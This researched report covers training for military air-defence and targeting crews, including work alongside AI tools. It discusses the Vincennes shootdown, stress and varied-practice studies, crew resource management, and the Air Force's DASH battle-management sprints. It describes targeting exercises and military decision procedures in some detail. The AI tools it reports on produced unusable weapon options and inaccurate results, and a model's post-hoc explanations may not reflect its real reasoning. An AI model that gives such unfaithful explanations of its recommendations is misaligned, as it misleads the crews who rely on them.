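Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had been decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last report might have been pivotal. He censured the air-warfare officer for failing to check it, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure.

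### What Aegis had identified

Kahn and colleagues, comparing Patriot and Aegis, write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and ascending. Fogarty's report supports only the claim that it was ascending. Aegis had the correct altitude and a transponder code of the type airliners use, but military aircraft can transmit that type of code too, and Iranian ones had done so. The radar could not show operators how large the aircraft was. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which remained a matter for human judgement.

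Aegis supplied accurate measurements but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The crew had to work out what the measurements meant, so the incident does not show that crews should trust the system more. Their task was harder because the large screens could not show altitude and the transponder equipment did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. Ding blames software development for this, as he does for the Patriot losses. Better displays might well have saved the airliner, but the crew would still have had to decide what a climbing, silent aircraft intended.

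USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had less advanced equipment, but its electronics specialists correctly identified the airliner's transponder signal, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. He did not tell the crew of Vincennes, Cox writes, because he assumed that they had better information than he did.

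### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

The crew of the Vincennes had trained for much of what they met that day. Before reaching the Gulf, they practised against missiles, small boats and attacking aircraft. In one exercise near an air base in the Philippines, they had to pick out attackers from ordinary air traffic. But the ship had left early, at short notice, and missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that the sailors had spent a full year training on Aegis, with simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of battle.

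Their experience in the Gulf had not prepared them for airliners either. Fogarty found that American ships there had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the previous month. Only two of those aircraft were airliners, and 125 were Iranian military aircraft. Yet more than 1,700 airline flights passed through one control centre in the region in a week. Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, using airliner codes, close to simulated attackers. He also asked for a study of stress among the crews of modern warships.

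The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme ran through much of the 1990s and brought together Navy laboratories, universities, companies and serving crews. Its researchers built a laboratory with six workstations that simulated part of an Aegis ship's combat information centre, the room where the Vincennes crew had sat. Teams, typically of five people, tracked aircraft and ships there while the researchers varied the workload and how ambiguous the contacts were.

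According to *recognition-primed decision making*, one theory behind the programme, experienced people under time pressure rarely compare options. They recognise a familiar type of situation, think of the action that usually works, and take it if they see no obvious problem. This is fast and usually effective. The theory also describes how the Vincennes crew went wrong, since a fighter taking off to support gunboats was a familiar type of situation, and Iranian jets had done something similar in April.

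The programme tried two remedies. Its training taught people to cope with stress, question their assessments and coordinate under a heavy workload. Its experimental display, the Decision Support System, unlike standard consoles, showed the evidence for and against competing explanations of a contact. TADMUS researchers later reported that both had improved performance under stress, and they spent the programme's last two years testing them together. They measured performance by how well teams handled laboratory scenarios, so the results are good evidence that the skills can be taught, but much weaker evidence of how a crew would act with a real aircraft approaching.

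### Why nobody can write the rules in advance

Almost everything that the Vincennes crew noticed about Flight 655 fitted an attack. It also fitted an airliner.

| What the crew noticed | Why it also fitted an airliner |
|---|---|
| The aircraft took off from a military airfield | Airliners used the same airfield |
| It flew straight at the ship | The ship was about a mile from the centre of the airway |
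| It flew three or four miles off the centre of the airway | The airway was 20 miles wide |
| It ignored radio warnings | The pilot was busy with air traffic control, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they meant |
| It gave off no detectable radar signals | None of the three American ships nearby detected the airliner's weather radar |

Each exception to a rule about when to fire creates a gap that an enemy can use, and closing that gap puts innocent people at risk. Under the rule "Fire at an unidentified aircraft that comes within ten miles and ignores warnings", the crew would have shot down the airliner. Adding "unless it is climbing" would have saved it, but Iranian pilots could then have learned to approach a warship safely by climbing.

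On land, the law of armed conflict raises the same difficulty. Attackers have to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A man with a rifle outside a house could be a fighter, a farmer or a night watchman. The rifle is weaker evidence that he is a fighter in a village where every household owns one than in a city under curfew. A course can teach such differences for a region the trainers know, but they vary from place to place and change as the war goes on.

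Proportionality is even harder. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. There is no common unit for weighing three civilian lives against the death of a battalion commander, whose death might bring a large advantage the night before an offensive and very little after a ceasefire. A force can set limits, such as requiring a general's approval above a certain number of expected civilian deaths, but the general must still judge whether the attack is proportionate.

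The outcome of a strike is not enough to show whether the decision to launch it was sound, because the law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. An operator who learned only from results would sometimes draw the wrong lesson, such as faulting a careful strike that killed a family nobody could have detected, or approving a reckless one that happened to hit an empty house.

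Operators often can't learn from a decision to fire because nobody finds out whether it was right. Vincennes reported at 07:19 that it had shot down an F-14, and a few minutes later its headquarters confirmed the kill. The ship had actually shot down an airliner with 290 people on board, and the mistake came to light because the plane was overdue in Dubai. When a missile hits a truck at night, usually nobody is tracking the truck's arrival, so a mistake can go unnoticed.

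### Varied and unpredictable practice

Trainers cannot list situations that nobody has foreseen, but they can at least keep crews from learning a fixed list of answers. Airline training has long had this problem. In one study, NASA researchers gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies they had practised in training. The pilots did well when an emergency came in the practised form, but less reliably when it came unannounced. *Study of airline pilots highlights the danger of relying on predictable scenarios* (Dolan, 2018) describes a later experiment that also implies people who can do a task when they expect it may fail when it surprises them.

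Dutch researchers published a direct test of a remedy in 2018. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that few of them knew well. When one engine fails on such an aircraft, the other pushes it sideways and makes it roll. The pilot can counter this with the controls only above a certain speed, about 80 knots in this case. Adding power below that speed makes both effects worse.

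All the pilots spent about half an hour flying 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten flew them in a predictable way, repeating the same failure several times in a row after the researchers had told them what would happen and how to respond. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the wind, the timing and the side of the aircraft affected. Before each new problem, they told these pilots only that something would go wrong.

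The main test took place at a new airport. One engine gradually lost power after take-off began, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately, but nobody had shown them how to land with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots in the predictable group, four came down elsewhere and four lost control. When their speed fell to 80 knots, the predictable group had the good engine at 56 per cent power on average, compared with 19 per cent in the varied group. The varied group seems to have understood why power was dangerous, while some of the others had learned only a procedure.

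But the varied group had been slower to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the two courses by performance in class would have chosen the worse one.

Each group had only ten pilots, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 per cent after varied practice, and from 3 to 56 per cent after predictable practice. The pilots also took the test straight after the practice, so the results cannot show how long the advantage lasts.

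Another result from the same experiment matters more for war. Before the main test, the pilots flew with an airspeed indicator that read too low. The fault was unrelated to engines or rudders, and the researchers included it to check that the groups were otherwise alike. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the other group 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Varied practice helped the pilots with a new problem that rested on a principle they had met before, but there is no good evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. A test this small could have missed a modest improvement.

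An instructor preparing analysts could follow the same method by mixing false labels, missing labels, old images and correct nominations in one session, without saying which comes next. The analysts' performance will probably look worse for the first few days. The instructor also has to choose the underlying principles well, since those are what carry over to new situations.

### Questioning one's own account

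Varied practice gives people more explanations to choose from, but they also need a reason to doubt the one they have already chosen. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report prepared with the help of AI said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how American forces prepared to intercept the ship. An analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account rests on four anonymous sources. The case is useful for trainers because a fluent report of something alarming gives readers a complete story and little reason to look for another.

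In one strand of the TADMUS research, naval officers learned to assemble the evidence into a story about what the other side was doing and why, and then to look for facts that did not fit. They could explain such facts away, but had to notice how many assumptions this required. Finally, they planned for the possibility that they were wrong. An instructor might tell an officer that an infallible crystal ball had ruled out the officer's explanation, and ask for another that fitted the same facts.

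In the Vincennes case, the story would be that an F-14 had taken off to help the gunboats and was diving at the ship. The crew would then expect a falling altitude, a military code that kept appearing and perhaps radar signals. Instead they had a code that appeared once, no radar signals and a rising altitude on every console that displayed altitude. Each mismatch can be excused, because an F-14 pilot can leave the radar off, change codes and climb before diving. But the attack story requires all three excuses, while the "late airliner" story requires only one stray signal. The crew can count the excuses in a few seconds and see which fact to check next.

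In experiments with serving officers, those who had taken this training found more evidence that conflicted with their assessment and thought of more alternative explanations. This is encouraging, but finding more reasons for doubt does not guarantee the right answer. Doubt also takes time. Rogers did question the F-14 story at 20 miles, when he held his fire because he had no radar signals, and the delay left him less time later. If the aircraft had been a fighter, he could have lost his ship by asking more questions. Instructors therefore need to teach officers when to stop questioning, for example when no remaining check could change the decision before the deadline.

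### Stress, mistakes and decision games

Surprise and stress are different problems. *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare or puzzling events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening ones to startle them. The petty officer on the Vincennes was under great stress but apparently not surprised, because everything seemed to confirm what he already believed. Crist recommended that the Navy include overload and stress in its battle simulations and measure their effects on participants.

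Stress training usually has three stages. Instructors first explain how stress affects attention and memory. Trainees then learn the skill in calm conditions, and finally practise it with noise, time pressure and competing tasks, which the instructors increase gradually. Trainees who started under heavy stress would mostly learn that they cannot cope. For aviation, *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* recommends varied unexpected scenarios as a way to reduce fear responses. The Dutch experiment supports this only weakly. Pilots with varied practice rated their fright at 2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.65 for the others, and the difference may be due to chance. No exercise can make people believe that they are about to die or to kill someone, so a calm performance in a simulator is weak evidence of how someone will perform in the worst moments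 of a war.

Allowing mistakes means letting a wrong decision run until the trainee sees its consequences, instead of stopping the exercise to correct it. Three of the Dutch pilots with varied practice lost control during their training runs, which could have taught them how the aircraft behaved near its limits. Their group's advantage remained when the researchers left those three out, so mistakes may be helpful but not essential.

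When an analyst approves a false nomination in an exercise, the instructor could show them the simulated strike and then footage of who was in the building. To keep analysts from becoming too suspicious, the instructor should also show them the result of wrongly rejecting a nomination, such as a launcher that fires at a friendly base an hour later.

Decision games are the cheapest method. An instructor describes a situation in a paragraph and a sketch map, gives people a few minutes to decide and write their orders, and asks them to defend their reasoning to the group. A platoon can play three in an afternoon without a simulator, and because the situations need no software, the instructor can change one fact and ask what anyone would now do differently. Marines have used such games for decades. The case for them rests mostly on this long use and their resemblance to varied practice, rather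 than on measured results. The games also give no practice in noticing cues, because the written problem states facts, such as an altitude reading, that an operator could overlook in a real situation.

Hawley and colleagues warn that all such training must build on solid routine expertise. They saw three obstacles in Army air defence: too little time to train before people changed jobs, poor training, and soldiers' weak motivation to develop as professionals. They expected adaptive crews to remain the exception unless the Army dealt with these problems. More recently, Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind USS Gettysburg's downing of an American jet in 2024.

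### From the simulator to war

In all these studies, someone who knew the answer wrote the test. The Dutch researchers designed their final scenario so that the principle from the practice runs would help, which was reasonable for an experiment about learning. In war, the principles people have practised may not help. The airspeed test suggests that people may gain little from training when the new problem rests on a different principle. Trainers cannot know beforehand which principles will matter, for the same reason that they cannot simulate a fault nobody knows about.

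The pilot studies are also less relevant to targeting than they seem, because they measure how people respond to a surprise they have noticed, while the harder part of an analyst's job is noticing the problem at all. When an aircraft rolls to one side, the pilot knows that something is wrong. In the Dutch test, every pilot noticed that the aircraft was becoming hard to control, and the difficulty was deciding what to do. A false target nomination looks like a true one, so the analyst may feel no surprise. Most of the Vincennes crew felt none either.

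The participants also made no real decisions to kill, and none weighed civilian lives against a military advantage. The pilots had a clear goal, which was to reach a runway, and an observer could see whether they had reached it.

A defender of this training can reply that trainers do not need to foresee the situation, because some checking habits work in almost any situation. On the Vincennes, for example, the air-warfare officer needed to look at the altitude on the console in front of him, which required no practice with late airliners, misdirected transponder equipment or reused track numbers. The same habit of reading the original measurement before repeating someone's account of it would help an analyst given a vehicle label or an officer given a report about a ship's cargo.

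The experiments support this reply only in part. The TADMUS results suggest that people can learn a general routine for questioning an assessment and use it in new scenarios, although these were still broadly similar naval scenarios. But the Dutch pilots gained no clear advantage on the unrelated fault, and students in the Berlin experiments who had learned to watch for missing alarms still accepted a false diagnosis. A habit seems to transfer when people can tell that the new situation calls for it, which they may not be able to do when the failure is unfamiliar.

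Tying the check to a moment in the decision solves part of this problem. Crowe thought officers could not double-check every report in battle, but he wanted them to confirm important ones, especially those that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire. A crew can learn this as a drill in which, before anyone fires, a second person reads the one measurement on which the decision now depends. The drill does not require anyone to sense that something is wrong. It would have worked on Vincennes, but it would fail if the measurement were false or the crew chose the wrong one.

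### One ambiguous nomination, six times

An instructor could combine these methods in one exercise. The software nominates a farmhouse as an enemy command post, with 88 per cent confidence. Four cars have arrived within an hour, the roof has an antenna, and a phone that belonged to an enemy commander is inside. The cars may leave in 15 minutes. The analyst can accept the nomination, reject it or ask for more evidence. They must also write down what they think is happening, which facts do not fit, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

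| Run | What the instructor changes | What the analyst has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the house is a command post | Whether the evidence supports the label |
| 2 | The commander's brother now has the phone, and the cars have come for a funeral. Earlier footage shows families arriving | That the same signs fit another story |
| 3 | The building is a garage in a town. Two reports support the label, but one copies the other | That there is only one source |
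| 4 | The target is real. The analyst has four minutes, a second nomination to handle and a superior demanding an answer | Which check matters most |
| 5 | The target is real, and a family lives upstairs | What the commander needs to know to judge the expected harm |
| 6 | An outside writer supplies a case that the instructor has not seen | Whatever the writer has chosen |

In run 2, the instructor lets a wrong decision stand and then replays the footage. An analyst who concludes from this that gatherings are funerals has only learned another fixed rule, so run 3 changes the building, the town and the error but keeps the underlying problem that evidence can look stronger than it is. Run 4 adds pressure only after the analyst has practised calmly. The target in this run is real, so refusing to decide counts as a failure.

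Run 5 has no answer key, and the commander should take part. The instructor can repeat the run, changing one fact each time, such as the number of civilians upstairs (two, then ten) or the person in the house (a senior commander, then a driver). If someone becomes more willing to strike as the number of civilians rises, or gives the same answer whatever changes, the instructor can discuss that pattern.

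Run 6 is the only one that tests whether the analyst can handle something the instructor did not plan. The outside writer might move the coordinates by one building, so that every fact about the target is right but the missile would hit the house next door. A single case is weak evidence of one analyst's ability. If a force gave many analysts different cases from several writers, and gave a comparison group six ordinary drills, it could find out whether the varied course helped, though only with cases that a writer had imagined.

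The instructor should also repeat run 4 with a superior who dismisses the analyst's doubt. On the day of the shootdown, an officer on Vincennes said the aircraft might be an airliner and got a raised hand in reply. The captain of Sides had the same thought but never spoke up.

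## Training crews and staffs to work with AI together

A targeting staff that works with AI has many chances to repeat the mistake of the captain of USS Sides, who assumed that others knew more than he did. Suppose the software labels a water tanker a launcher with 71 per cent confidence. The analyst may pass on the doubtful label because the fires officer and the commander will also review it. These two may then approve it because the analyst passed it on, although neither may have seen the picture or the confidence score.

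Three reviewers who each independently catch 60 per cent of wrong nominations would let through about 3 in 50. If the second and third trust the first instead of checking, 20 in 50 get through. If all three check less carefully because they rely on each other, and each catches only 20 per cent, about 26 in 50 get through, more than the 20 that one careful analyst working alone would miss.

Independent checks can also lead a staff to reject more good nominations. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 4 per cent of good nominations and any of them can veto, the staff loses about 110 of 950 good nominations, compared with 38 for a single reviewer. When one reviewer doubts a nomination, the staff should therefore check it together before rejecting it.

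Adding a second person does not automatically provide an independent check. In 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues compared people working alone and in pairs on a simulated flight task. Pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not report and to follow its wrong directions.

### What aviation teaches its crews

In December 1978 the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The first officer and flight engineer knew fuel was running low and mentioned it, but neither got the captain to act. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American accident investigators recommended that airlines train captains to use their crews' knowledge and train junior crew members to be assertive. Airlines developed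 this training into *crew resource management*, which teaches crews to share information, divide up the monitoring and challenge one another. A targeting staff could adapt its routines roughly as follows.

| In the cockpit | In a targeting staff |
|---|---|
| One pilot flies and the other monitors | Each check has one named owner. The analyst judges the vehicle's shape, and an intelligence officer finds out whether two reports share a source |
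| One pilot changes an automated setting and the other reads it back from the display | Whoever receives a nomination opens the original image and describes the vehicle before reading the label |
| Pilots make set callouts at set points | Before approval, each person states what they checked themselves and what they took from the software |
| A worried pilot states the concern, proposes an action and asks for agreement | "I'm concerned about this target. The rear is round, like a tank for liquids. I want a lower drone pass before we assign a weapon. Do you agree?" |
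| A pilot who gets no proper answer to two challenges takes control | Two unanswered challenges put the target on hold until a senior officer outside the cell has looked at it |

The third routine, saying where a claim came from, matters most with AI. By the time a nomination reaches the fires officer, "the software labels this a launcher, from one image 40 minutes old" has usually been shortened to "launcher". Stating the source lets the next person notice that nobody has checked the claim.

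An instructor can make a staff practise this by splitting the evidence among its members. The analyst gets an ambiguous image, the intelligence officer gets a report that the village well has failed, and the fires officer gets a track of the truck leaving a water depot. None of these is alarming alone. The staff will recognise that the truck is a water tanker only if people say aloud what they have, so the instructor scores whether everyone had heard each fact before the approval.

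These routines are harder to use in targeting than in a cockpit. Two pilots sit side by side and see the same instruments, while members of a targeting staff may work in different buildings and know each other only through chat. Pilots who ignore a warning may die with their passengers, but a targeting staff's mistakes rarely endanger the staff itself. A cell with 72 seconds for each decision also doesn't have time to run five routines on every target, so it would need to reserve them for cases such as targets with a single source, civilians nearby or a label that changed shortly before approval.

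Aviation research provides good evidence that crew training changes behaviour, but weaker evidence that it improves safety. When Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies in 2001, they found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently in simulators, but they could not establish that it had reduced accidents.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The fullest public comparisons of military crews with and without AI come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, software developers built tools while air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in battle, tried them in simulated combat. The sprints tested software more than training, but they give some idea of what crews will have to check.

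The first Air Force DASH sprint, in April 2025, was about working out which actions toward something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it, were possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software from four companies and a military team. In an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), Colonel Christopher Cannon reported that decisions took a seventh of the time with the software. It also generated three times as many valid solutions, and its errors were "on par with human error", though Cannon gave no figure for either error rate. Since the crews used the software in their second scenario, some of the gain may have come from practice.

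The second sprint, in July, focused on how fires officers choose the best weapon for a known target. Six companies and a military team took part. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people alone and was about as accurate as they were. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew could not read nearly that many, so it depends on the software's ranking. About 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over from Cannon, said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent.

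Other figures for the same sprint do not match. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund called the software sixteen times faster, and a battle manager said the work took about ten minutes without AI. Major General Robert Claude said that people took 16 minutes to produce three options, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from his figures that the software was 400 times faster per option. Some of these figures may include the time a person took to decide, while others may include only the software's computing time.

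Claude also said that some of the options were unusable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for use in cloudy weather. A battle manager who checked only range and flying time would miss the problem. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

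In the third sprint, that September, American, Canadian and British operators had to produce whole courses of action, including routes, refuelling, jamming and timing. According to the Air Force results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met the same standard.

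Ohlund himself qualified this comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators beyond their normal training, put them under stress and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified data. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool, meanwhile, reformatted all the data so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

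The result also compares the best tool with people in general, and software alone with people alone. It does not show how well a crew would do with the software, which depends on whether the crew can spot the bad 3 per cent. It also cannot show that developers had solved the infrared problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather, which staff added by hand as closed airfields and delays.

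In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks into one workflow and added Space Force personnel to the crews. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and, a week later, completed five or six in that time, though the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still under way. Linking tools lets errors accumulate. If each of three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and none corrected the others, only about 73 per cent of the final plans would be free of error. A crew that saw only the finished plan could not tell which tool had made a mistake.

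Air Combat Command's official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley), dates the latest sprint to July 2026. It describes rules of engagement that changed during the scenario but gives no figures for speed or error.

All the performance figures come from the Air Force or its personnel. They are good evidence that software can quickly produce many plausible options, but much weaker evidence of how well crews judge those options, because none of the figures measures how many flawed options people caught. The Air Force could test whether training helps by seeding each tool's output with known errors, training a randomly chosen half of the crews to challenge and cross-check that output, and counting the errors that reach the final plan and the sound options that crews reject.

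### Getting to know the software

Officials praised the first DASH tools for needing very little training. A crew can quickly learn which buttons to press, but it also has to predict what the software will do. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching this to 60 people at a university, nearly all of them keen video-game players. Each participant flew one simulated aircraft and could direct a second one controlled by software. The two aircraft had four minutes to find targets and identify the weapons protecting them. Identifying a weapon meant flying within its range, and the software's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's.

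Twenty people read a six-page description of how the software chose its path and what its strengths and weaknesses were. Another twenty flew a practice round with it and could try any command without risk. The rest learned only how to give commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest, but the groups played differently. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the sturdier aircraft towards the weapons. The readers often used only that aircraft for the dangerous work, which gave them steady scores of around 1,300, but they usually missed the large bonus for finishing early. Those who had practised were more willing to let the software run by itself because they had already seen what it did. Several of the others avoided that mode because they did not understand it and would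 not experiment once the score counted.

Reading and practice also left different gaps. Eight readers said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised could describe what the software did but knew less about why it did it. Seven participants steered the second aircraft so closely that they neglected their own, and they often became overwhelmed or took heavy damage.

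Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration. This is sensible, but they did not test the combination. By the last two rounds, the unprepared group was also playing much like the others. Their software followed fixed rules and gave no false information, so the experiment cannot show which method best prepares people to catch errors. For free exploration, members of a targeting staff could spend an afternoon trying to make the system fail, then tell each other what they found.

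In 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the US National Academies to examine human-AI teams (Asiala and McCarthy, *TG of the Month*). There was little research to draw on at the time. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) has a chapter on training, which starts from the strong evidence that team training helps groups of people. For teams that include AI, the chapter mostly lists research still to be done: what the training should contain, whether established methods still work, how to give people realistic expectations, and what kind of simulator they need. The committee also thought that AI developers too often assume they know what good teaming is.

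### Simulators for crews that include AI

Most military simulators were designed to reproduce vehicles, sensors and weapons. A crew can practise with a realistic radar picture but without the software that will interpret it in war, or with an instructor playing the software's part from a script. Either way, the crew doesn't see how the real software fails. An instructor who invents a wrong answer tends to choose one that a person might give.

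Security rules make it difficult to use the real software in training. Approval to run new software on classified networks can take months, so the DASH organisers used unclassified data that only approximated what the crews knew. Simulators can also leave out important conditions such as weather. If the simulation has no clouds, a crew cannot learn to catch the AI's mistake when it proposes an infrared weapon for a cloudy day.

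One proposal is a research simulator designed for teams. Sonalysts, where Asiala and McCarthy work, surveyed twelve of its employees with command-and-control experience before designing one. The employees wanted several linked teams, a large volume of incoming data, and participants who could talk, write and meet face to face. They did not insist that the simulator copy a military task exactly.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's "orchestrator" is a government-owned interface that lets different companies' tools exchange data and work behind one screen. The Air Force uses it for experiments, but trainers could use a similar interface to put the current version of a tool into an exercise and swap in the new version after an update. Current command systems have no built-in simulation for trying out courses of action during an operation, and Corbett is developing one for the US Army (*AGAMOTTO*,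 2026). A staff could presumably rehearse on such a system between operations, using the same screens it uses in war.

When an exercise uses real software, an instructor can introduce an error by changing the software's inputs rather than its outputs. For example, cutting off the weather feed can cause the weapon-matching tool to make its own mistake, and any tool that depends on it will then build on that mistake as it would in war. But the software may still work correctly without the feed, so scripted errors remain better for comparing crews, who all need to face the same error.

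### Reviewing an exercise when one participant is a model

An after-action review relies on asking people why they acted as they did, which does not work with a language model. The model will produce a plausible explanation of an earlier recommendation, but it generates that explanation only when asked, and the explanation may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Instructors learn more by running the model again with one input changed, such as leaving out a single report, to see whether the recommendation changes.

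They can do this only if they have a record of the model's version, everything it received, and its full output, with rankings and confidence scores. For a language model, the record must include the exact instructions, the documents it retrieved and its settings, and even then a rerun may give a different answer. The record should also show what each screen displayed at each moment, what people opened, and what they said or typed to one another. The software in the July 2026 sprint let crews and developers see measurements of the decision process after each trial. Similar software would be a useful start, but it would not reveal who had looked at a reading without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did.

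Suppose a tool recommends an infrared-guided weapon, the fires officer assigns it, and cloud hides the target. The remedy depends on who could have known about the cloud, so it is true but not very helpful to say only that the AI got it wrong.

| What the record shows | What failed | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The weather report reached neither the tool nor the crew | The data supply | Repair the feed, and teach crews to notice when it is silent |
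| The tool had the report, but no screen showed it to the crew | The model and the display | Tell the developers, and put the weather beside the recommendation |
| The report was one click away and nobody opened it | The model and the crew's checking | Give the check an owner and practise it |
| The officer read the report but did not connect cloud with the sensor | The model and the officer's knowledge | Teach the limits of each weapon |
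| Another member of staff saw the problem and kept quiet, or spoke and got no answer | The model and the crew's communication | Practise challenging and answering |

In the last three rows, the model made an error and the crew failed to catch it. Reviewers should record these failures separately so that the crew can learn from missing the error and the developers can hear about the model's fault.

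Hindsight makes missed clues look obvious, so reviewers can give the same recorded situation to other crews who don't know the outcome. If five out of six also assign the weapon, changing the screen or the procedure will probably help more than correcting the first crew. Reviews also depend on people being willing to admit what they overlooked. Aviation encourages this by protecting many voluntary safety reports from punishment. A force that used exercise logs to discipline analysts would soon get less honest reviews.

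### Is the software a teammate?

One commander in the DASH programme called the tools "digital teammates". Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to such language because it implies more than designers can deliver and may leave users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the software serves people's goals and that people remain in control.

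The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* accepts that these arguments have merit but still describes people and AI systems as teams. It defines a team by interdependence. A map does not adjust to what the soldier using it does, but an AI system and its operators may each have to respond to the other's work. The report notes that armed forces have long worked with animals, so a team member need not be human, and that calling something a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. It also argues that the word directs designers towards what software would need in order to coordinate with people and back them up, though it concedes that systems at the time fell far short of this.

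The two sides agree that people should be in charge, but disagree over whether the word "teammate" does more to guide designers or to mislead users. It may do both. A good human teammate who feels uneasy will usually speak up, knows roughly what the others know, and can answer for a mistake afterwards. Targeting software may have no way to flag a problem its developers did not anticipate, and it cannot be held responsible. An analyst who expects it to behave like a colleague may take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

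Calling the AI a "tool" has risks too. People seldom question a map, and a fires officer who treats a ranked list of weapons the same way may never ask what it left out. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is the wrong goal for a crew if the agent's plans contain errors that only someone uneasy about relying on it would look for.

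Trainers could measure the effect of calling software a "teammate" by describing the same software to some crews as a teammate and to others as a tool, then comparing the mistakes each group makes. Meanwhile, a staff can name each piece of software after what it does. Saying "The vehicle classifier labels this a launcher" reminds everyone that a person still has to check the vehicle.

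## How long to train, how to certify and how to keep skills

An armed force can judge whether operators are ready by counting the time they have spent in training or by testing what they can do. Counting time is easier, and much of the US Army's training has worked that way, with fixed-length courses that everyone finishes on the same day. Training times for comparable jobs are still useful to know, because a much shorter course needs some explanation.

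### Training times for comparable jobs

In the mid-2000s Hawley and colleagues asked people who knew the Patriot system how long a newcomer took to qualify for the crew that fights the air battle. They compared the answers with the times for Israel's Patriot crews and American en route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports.

| Job | Formal courses | Work in the unit or centre before full qualification | Shortest total |
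|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 4 months | 4 months | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | Nearly 5 months | 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | 15 months | 16 months | 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months | 24 to 36 months | 28 to 40 months |

The US Army's course for enlisted Patriot operators lasted 19 weeks, but more than half of it covered maintenance, leaving less than ten weeks for the air battle. Israeli air-defence officers and American air traffic controllers trained for longer, and they spent much of the extra time on the job before they took charge. After the air-defence course, an Israeli officer trained on simulators in the unit for about a year before joining a crew that answered real alerts. New controllers spent four months at an academy, where each student had one instructor to coach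 them and another to check their skills. They then served as apprentices until they had passed performance tests and a mentor judged them ready to direct traffic alone.

Hawley and colleagues did not claim that Israel or the air traffic service had found the right length. They had no error rates to compare, so the figures cannot show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes. The Israeli total also includes leadership courses and time served between ranks. The researchers also relied on Donald Norman's estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

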